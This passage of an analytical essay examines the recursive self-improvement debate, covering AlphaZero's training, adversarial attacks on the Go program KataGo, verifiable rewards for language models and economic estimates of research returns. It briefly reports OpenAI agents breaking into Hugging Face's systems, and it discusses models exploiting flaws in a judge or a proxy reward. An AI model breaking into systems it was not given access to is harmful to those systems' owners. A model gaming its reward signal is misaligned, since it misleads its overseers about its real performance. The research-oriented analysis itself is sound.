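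If AI also sped up the later stages, so that hospitals could reorganise in two years instead of eight, the total would fall to three years and four months. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to find ways around bottlenecks, as people have often done. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a model might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years under present rules.

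This argument works well for hospitals but is weak for AI companies, because a laboratory can put a new model to work on its own code without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to slow the software loop. Some harms also don't depend on adoption. For example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies.

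Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim. They think self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because outside limits apply to building powerful systems as well as using them. This claim depends on how much research needs more chips, data and experiments, and someone could reject it while still accepting that institutions change slowly.

### Who supplies the judgement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Models have recently made large gains in mathematics and coding, where a program can score their answers. But something has to supply the training signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio cites a technical paper that treats any self-improvement loop as a bet that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgement. A model that gets better at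 tasks with such a signal may not get better at choosing which tasks are worth doing.

He also expects copies of the same model to run out of ideas, because they share the same training and tend to make the same choices. He compares this closed loop to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. He cites a 2026 test in which agents working on open research questions failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. He accepts that developers could build in more variety, but considers that a very different job from running many agents on tasks that a program can grade.

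Salvaggio accepts that AI has become much better at work that can be checked, including code. He denies that this amounts to a machine improving itself, or that rising test scores show such a machine is close. His description of the present is largely right. People still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). OpenAI likewise says of its own work that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

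But progress could accelerate without anything that counts as a self. *Recursive self improvement is three different things* points out that better software around an unchanged model can produce powerful and even dangerous agents, and calls this an improvement "of systems, not of minds". *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, predicts that automation will raise each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. That could greatly speed up research even if people still chose every goal.

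Salvaggio's argument is stronger as a claim about bottlenecks. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who can each evaluate 20 results a week. It can use at most 20,000 results a week, even if its agents produce 20 million. To go faster, it would have to hire more people, make each of them quicker or let AI evaluate the results. The disagreement is then about whether AI can learn to judge research that no program can score.

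### What would count against the sceptics, and who has moved

Because the arguments deny different things, evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

| Sceptical claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No single system will pull far ahead | One company's lead keeps growing over several generations of models, although rivals can hire its staff and study its products |
| AI cannot make its own abilities accelerate | Progress keeps speeding up while research staff and computing power stay the same |
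| Society will take decades to change | A heavily regulated field such as medicine reorganises around AI within a few years |
| Research still needs human goals and judgement | Agents choose their own questions and drop failed approaches over many rounds, and experts rate the results as highly as human work |

Computing power has been growing more than threefold a year, so fast progress alone is not yet strong evidence against Chollet.

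Narayanan and Kapoor also predict, more narrowly, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that a large amount of extra computation would help little with forecasting, unlike with chess. An AI that was generally more persuasive than people would make their prediction about persuasion less plausible, but it would not strictly refute it, because the prediction covers only actions against a person's own interests.

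Their position on self-improvement has shifted since 2025. In September of that year, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was not a "crux" for them and that researchers were "nowhere close" to it. They conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 this condition was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards it.

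They still believe that the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. But they also want to speed up the slowest steps, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs. If regulators took that advice and medicine changed within a few years, the forecast of slow change would be wrong, even though the result would support the claim that institutions set the pace.

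## What AlphaZero shows about machines that learn without human examples

Salvaggio asks who supplies the training signal when a system improves itself. In a board game, the rules supply it by determining who won. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from that signal alone, without using human games, and beat a champion program in each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero. A year later, the journal *Science* published a fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

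### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which is a first guess at which moves are worth considering. It also outputs a value between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

The search looks ahead by running simulations, 800 for each move during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. Earlier Go programs judged a position partly by playing quick games from it to the end, but AlphaZero uses only the network.

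At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score. The scoring rule comes from AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

score(a) = Q(a) + c₁ × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

Here a is a possible move and Q(a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through it. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position. The constant c₁ sets how much the program explores. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far, while the rest of the formula favours moves with a high P(a) that few simulations have tried.

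Suppose the search has run 16 simulations on three possible moves, and c₁ is 1.25, which is close to the value AlphaZero used:

| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.25 × 0.5 × 4 ÷ 11 = 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Bishop | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 4 ÷ 6 = 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pawn | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

The next simulation tries the pawn move, even though it has the lowest average, because the search has looked at it only once. If the new position is worth −0.6, the pawn move's average drops to −0.3 and its score to 0.04. The bishop move then has the highest score, 0.46, so the following simulation tries it.

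In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often in its search. In training, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to how often it tried that move, and adds noise to the network's probabilities so that it doesn't keep playing the same lines.

### How the network learns from the search

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, because it has looked at what happens next. Training makes the network imitate the search. If the 800 simulations end up as 200 for the knight, 560 for the bishop and 40 for the pawn, the search's proportions are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, whereas the network had guessed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program stores the position with these proportions and, once the game is over, the result. It then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

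l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c₂‖θ‖²

The game's result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of z. The search's proportions are π and the network's probabilities are p. The dot means the program multiplies each proportion by the logarithm of the matching probability and adds up the results. The network's weights are θ, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This sum, multiplied by the small constant c₂, discourages extreme weights.

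If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the (z − v)² term of the loss is 0.64. The term that compares the network's move probabilities with the search's is 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if the two matched exactly. The updated network then guides new searches, which start from better guesses and find better moves. These moves become the next training targets.

Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055, for the network alone, to 5,185. On the Elo scale, a player who is 200 points ahead should win about 75 per cent of games.

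### Nine hours on 5,000 chips

AlphaZero started from random weights and played itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Silver and colleagues reported these results in 2018:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2 per cent of games |
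| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | Won 61 per cent of games |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure people often repeat without mentioning the hardware. The full training run took nine hours on 5,000 chips, which is about five years of work for one chip. During those nine hours, the program played 44 million games of chess.

AlphaZero's chess victory over Stockfish held up in more extensive testing. The 2017 paper reported a 100-game match at one minute per move, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. For the 2018 paper, DeepMind played 1,000 games with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move, and added matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening library. AlphaZero won those matches too. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from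 better selection of which positions to examine.

Human examples were unnecessary in Go, and possibly a handicap. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game, while Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on expert games. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

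### What improved and what people wrote

AlphaZero improves itself in a narrow sense. Its network gets better, which improves the results of its search, but the search procedure, the loss function and the design of the network stay as people wrote them. When DeepMind wanted a stronger AlphaGo Zero, its researchers doubled the number of main building blocks in the network from 20 to 40 and trained it for 40 days, two decisions the program could not have made itself.

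AlphaZero's training loop also never makes itself faster. A simulation takes as much computing at the end of training as at the beginning, and skill at chess does not help anyone design a better learning method. In the growth equation for software, AlphaZero's progress adds nothing to research labour. The loop does run for many rounds, unlike Yudkowsky's compiler, which gains nothing from a second pass. But it is not the self-sustaining acceleration at issue in the AGI debate.

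### Rules, cheap practice and a clear result

AlphaZero needs a problem with exact rules, very quick practice and an unambiguous result. Its search uses the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and recognise the end of a game. If each practice attempt were an hour-long laboratory experiment, 44 million attempts would take one laboratory about 5,000 years, or 5,000 laboratories a year. A program can score a finished game of chess instantly, but nobody can score a business strategy or a theory of history that way.

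Self-play also gives the learner an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little. AlphaZero always faced a player as good as itself, so its practice got harder as it improved.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, no longer needs the rules for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learns a model to use instead. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another part takes those numbers and a possible move and produces a new list for the situation after the move. A third part predicts the likely next moves, the value and any immediate reward. Training compares these predictions with what happened in real play over the next five steps. The numbers don't have to describe a board, as long as they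 lead to good predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and set a new record, with a median score about 20 times human level on a scale where random play scores zero. Planning helped much less in Atari than in Go, and searching beyond around 100 simulations did not improve Atari play further. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

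This removes only part of the first requirement. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position and the score from the real game. It also still needs to practice quickly and in large amounts. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames of each Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

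Self-play can leave large gaps in a program's ability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent by having it play KataGo repeatedly, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

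The opponent won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect. Human amateurs beat this opponent easily, but human experts can learn its method and use it against several superhuman programs. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, and even with 10 million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent of games.

In theory, idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real program trains only against opponents that play the way it does. If none of them ever attacks a ring of stones, the program is unlikely to learn to defend one.

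KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. KataGo learned to beat the original attack, but a new opponent won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Next, the researchers put a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of that program's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games at a lower search setting. Finally, they tried a different type of network, which had the same weakness. They therefore considered self-play itself a likely cause, though they did not test this directly.

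KataGo is still far better than any of these opponents at ordinary Go, so self-play did produce a strong player. But the attacks show that a very high average level of play can hide mistakes no competent person would make. A laboratory that let AI systems write and grade their own tests could have the same problem, and might not find out until someone outside that process checked for such mistakes.

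### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In October 2017, days after AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky argued that it favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) gives three reasons. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, although Hanson expected such accumulated knowledge to prevent sudden gains. It was also a simple system from one laboratory, not a combination of parts from many companies. Finally, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

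Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit a line to data. Programmers have had many such tools for decades, and most useful software still consists of complicated combinations of them. He expected a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's to need a great deal of that complexity. He cared about whether one small system could outgrow everyone else across that whole range, and he thought a result in one game was little evidence either way.

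Yudkowsky was right about human knowledge in Go, and the evidence on network design also supports him. Silver and colleagues found that switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Either gain would let a player win about 96 per cent of games against its former self. These gains come close to the "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improve a system's performance, which AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists among the things that would change Hanson's mind. But the newer type of network came from research on image recognition, so DeepMind drew on other people's work, as Hanson would expect.

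The lead did not last either. By 2019 several other groups had built self-taught Go programs, and anyone with a modest budget could use the method. KataGo, whose training would have taken a single graphics chip 513 days, beat one of these programs, which had won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

Hanson was right that the result was little evidence of breadth. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go. His comparison with sorting lists now looks weaker, because language models have since learned a very wide range of tasks with a single network and a fairly simple recipe, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. However, they did so by absorbing human writing, while AlphaGo Zero learned without that kind of accumulated knowledge. The 2017 result was therefore good evidence that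 a machine can improve very fast where practice takes few resources and the score is clear, but poor evidence about how much of the world meets those conditions.

### Checkable rewards for language models

Developers have since applied part of AlphaZero's method to the post-training of language models, using rewards that a program can compute. The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose paper *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

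DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it any human examples of step-by-step reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward came entirely from simple rules that checked whether the final answer matched the correct one, whether the code ran correctly, and whether the model used the required format. The model began to check its own work, reconsider and try other approaches without being told to.

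The training compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the answers that scored above the average more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, starting with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It added rewards based on human preferences only in the last stage, once the reasoning skills were well established. Even R1-Zero started from a model trained on a huge amount of human text, and people chose the problems it trained on.

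*Absolute Zero* (2025) gives that last job to the model as well. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. These can be used to make three kinds of puzzle. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns 3 into 7. The model may have to predict the 7 from the program and the 3, find an input that produces 7, or write the program from only a few inputs and outputs. The computer rejects any program that breaks the rules of the programming language, is unsafe, or gives different outputs on different runs.

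The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. The reward is higher the more often its attempts at a puzzle fail, but a puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing. This gives the model puzzles matched to its ability, much as self-play gave AlphaZero a well-matched opponent. But the method works only for puzzles that a computer can run, and it too starts from a model trained on human text.

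### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

Mathematics suits this approach because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof when the statement and proof are written in a precise language such as Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which each move is a step in Lean, and it learns with a version of AlphaZero's algorithm. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they reached the standard of a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

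By late 2026, AI was settling questions that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. This progress shows how far AI has come in a field where a computer can check the answers. It doesn't establish that AlphaZero's method was responsible, because a correct proof doesn't show how developers trained the model that found it. Computer verification also eases the shortage of human judgement that Salvaggio describes, because it lets a researcher accept a very long proof without reading every line.

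A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its author intended or that it matters. Similarly, in AI research, a program can time a piece of training code, which is how AlphaEvolve scores its attempts, but it cannot tell whether a research question is worth a year of work.

### Beyond the automatic check

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton think the approach can work much more widely. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data will not take AI far beyond human ability, and that future agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, and people would help choose which measurements count.

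Their proposal extends AlphaZero's result beyond games, but practice outside games can be slow and limited. An agent that gives health advice may wait months to learn whether the advice worked, and it cannot experiment on a patient the way AlphaZero practiced over 44 million games of chess. Heart rate also measures only part of health, whereas checkmate is the whole aim of chess. A system trained hard to lower a patient's heart rate may find ways to do so that don't help the patient.

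An experiment could show whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to other work. Developers would take two copies of a language model and train one further on proofs and code alone. Both would then do work that no program can score, such as proposing research projects, and experts would compare the results without knowing which copy produced them. A clear win for the trained copy would be evidence that the skills transfer. The evidence would be much stronger if the copy's advantage kept growing over several rounds of training without new human grading, because a single gain might only mean that the model had learned to use what it already knew.

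Developers could also train a second model to judge the first model's work, in place of the rules of a game. To test this, independent experts would have to rate the work before and after the first model trained against the judge. If their ratings rose along with the judge's scores, the method would have worked without an automatic check. If only the judge's scores rose, the first model would have learned to exploit flaws in the judge, much as a weak Go player with the right trick can exploit flaws in KataGo.

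## Whether more research effort can make up for harder ideas and scarce computing power

Even if AI systems did research as well as people, ideas would still get harder to find, and testing them would still take computing power. People who expect a software explosion think a vastly larger workforce could overcome these limits. The evidence on harder ideas slightly favors their view when computing power is left out, but it is very hard to interpret when computing power is included.

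### Chips needed 18 times as many researchers

The best-known study of research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. For decades, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and his co-authors found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

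Whether self-improvement can accelerate as ideas get harder to find depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. If chips had done the research themselves, with twice the density supplying twice the effort, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. It didn't accelerate, because engineers did the research and denser chips did not produce more engineers.

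The same method gives a far lower r for the US economy as a whole. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a fuller statistical model to Bloom's data and got about 0.25, but they could not rule out that researchers had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of figures are about as informative about their separate roles as three independent observations. Since few people would conclude that research is useless, this result is better taken as a reason to be wary of the method.

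### Estimating r from papers and doubling times

Erdil and colleagues also applied the method to AI. They measured progress by how fast software became more efficient, and effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

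*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) updated these estimates and added language models. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

| Field | Measure of progress | 90 per cent interval for r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute needed to reach a given accuracy | 0.727 to 2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a task | 0.380 to 2.708 |
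| Language models | Training compute needed to reach a given performance | 1.069 to 3.212 |

If the model and the data are sound, there is a 90 per cent chance that r lies in the interval. All three central estimates imply acceleration, but in computer vision and reinforcement learning r could easily be below 1.

The intervals are wide because each estimate relies on a single average rate of progress rather than a year-by-year record. For reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues knew only that efficiency had doubled about every 11 months over four years. That figure is consistent with a field that can sustain its pace or one that is progressing quickly before the good ideas run out. The interval for language models stays above 1, but that result assumes the number of papers is a good measure of effort.

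Much better data exist for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers have measured its strength hundreds of times and record how many tests they run each day. Software efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the whole record, they estimated r at 0.825, though the true value could still be above 1. Dividing growth rates can therefore overestimate r by a factor of about three. The tests also use computing time, so this r reflects the returns to running more experiments as much as the returns to hiring more people.

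### Which way the estimates could be wrong

The rapid growth of computing power over the same period probably makes these estimates too high, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ho and Whitfill also think that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring it directly, if anyone could, would give a lower r.

Other gaps make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run, not post-training or the tools around a model. They may also undervalue gains in researchers' ability.

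Counting only language researchers could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Language models rely on residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision researchers, whom the count leaves out. The true r is higher than the estimate if effort in the omitted fields grew more slowly than in language research, and lower if it grew faster.

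Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort that includes computing power. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute gets a weight of about two-thirds because that is roughly its share of research spending:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

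The answer also depends heavily on how fast software is improving, and published estimates differ a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been tripling each year, in line with recent growth in staff and chips. With that assumption, the estimates they collected imply very different values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
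| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Main training run, many models together | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts r exactly on the dividing line. Nobody can say with much confidence which side of the line AI research is on. In this calculation, as in the one for OpenAI, part of the growth in research effort comes from growth in compute, which would be absent in a software-only explosion.

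### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

How much that matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relationship with a formula that economists often use for two inputs. With equal weights, it is:

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L is research labour, K is the compute available for research, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and is assumed to stay constant whatever the mix of the two.

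If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can make nearly as much progress by thinking harder, choosing their experiments better and running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually helps little, just as hiring more drivers moves few extra goods once every lorry has a driver.

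Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each, so that F is 1, and then its labour rises tenfold while its compute stays the same. With easy substitution (σ = 2, so ρ = ½), effective effort becomes:

(½ × 1 + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3

With poor substitution (σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1), it becomes:

1 ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

The gap widens as the workforce grows. A thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 266 in the easy case but by just under 2 in the hard case, where adding researchers can never quite double it.

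Such a ceiling would rule out a lasting software explosion under almost any plausible value of r. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu observe that, in that case, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires only that r, measured for research effort as a whole, is above 1.

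If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1, the borderline case, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third. This lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and about 0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models is then only slightly above 1.

Chip shortages could prevent an intelligence explosion in the strict sense and still allow a very abrupt change. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) works out a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, with a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. Progress would not keep accelerating, but a decade's worth would take only four months.

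### How the answer flips

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company raises its compute per employee by more than 1 per cent when the relative price of compute falls by 1 per cent, compute and researchers are substitutes.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips. The estimated σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes and that a software explosion is at least plausible.

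They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because small ones might not show what works at that scale. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than its raw computing power. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

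The same history supports opposite conclusions because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training runs use four times as many calculations, an experiment near that scale costs twice as much. A company that buys much more compute per researcher seems to be replacing researchers with cheaper compute. But if it still runs about as many large experiments per researcher, even though their price has risen faster than pay, it seems unable to do without those experiments.

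Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, at every company and in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments a company could run constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

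The ratio of one to three came from press reports about OpenAI's 2024 budget, which Epoch AI interpreted very differently. The reports listed $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research", with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI distinguished the two, so it combined them into about $5 billion of research and development. It then estimated what the final training runs of released models must have cost, using evidence such as the likely size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. The estimate was about $500 million, which gives the 10 per cent share. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

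This shows that OpenAI considered experiments worth a lot of money, which fits with a bottleneck. It also means that a laboratory could not free up much more compute by reorganising. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion running models for customers. If it had cancelled every final training run and stopped serving customers, it would have had only about 50 per cent more compute for research, and an automated workforce would have needed some of that to run.

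### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Forethought expects better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need, but Chan and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for experiments near the frontier. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten near-frontier experiments and its software becomes twice as efficient. It can now reproduce last year's best model with half the compute. But it will also use the improvement to train a better model on all its compute, and an experiment at that new frontier will need as much compute as before, so the company can still run only ten.

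Experiments that use less compute therefore help most if small ones remain informative. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest one is a reliable guide, a laboratory can do a thousand useful experiments with the compute for one large run. For an acceleration to last, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, because a fixed level of skill raises the number of useful experiments only once. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 show that some extrapolation already works. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) offers evidence that the improvements that help most at large scale also tend to take the most compute to find and confirm.

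History also gives some reason to doubt that compute is a hard limit. The ratio of researchers to chips has changed enormously over the years without a shortage of either halting progress. Davidson found this objection compelling against the simple model, in which raw compute is the bottleneck, but less so against the version in which near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, because companies have never had to work for long with a growing staff while frontier runs stayed the same size.

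### Gains that appear only in large models

Compute may matter for using new ideas as well as finding them. Algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where that gain came from. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

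Most changes made little difference. For small models, all the tested changes together account for a gain of less than 10-fold, and improvements known only from other papers account for less than another 10-fold. The combined gain is under 100-fold, a tiny fraction of 22,000-fold.

The rest seems to come from changes whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, its advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's notable models. The other big change corrected how developers divided their compute between larger models and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. However, their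 own models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolated from small experiments, which is the practice in dispute.

If they are right, software progress on fixed chips would be slower than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

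An AI workforce confined to a fixed set of chips might still make progress by looking for algorithms that get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies kept buying more compute and wanted ways to use it. No one knows whether many algorithms that suit small scales are left to find.

The gains from separate improvements can overlap, which matters for the hope that AI will speed up training through thousands of minor ones. In the same experiments, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the efficiency gains from the separate changes, including the transformer, and got a total of 21.7. When they made all the changes at once, the model became only 7.9 times more efficient.

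### Whether algorithmic progress is really data progress

Some of the progress credited to better training methods may come from better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", according to Cunningham and colleagues. He was referring to better filtering of internet text and to the large sums companies spend on examples and practice tasks for post-training. If he is right, an AI workforce that improved only architectures and code would be working on the smaller source of algorithmic progress.

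In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues took the opposing view that most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of existing data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data selection contributed 3-fold or less, though they consider that figure highly uncertain. This counts against Millidge's claim as it applies to the main training run up to 2023, but has little bearing on post-training, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

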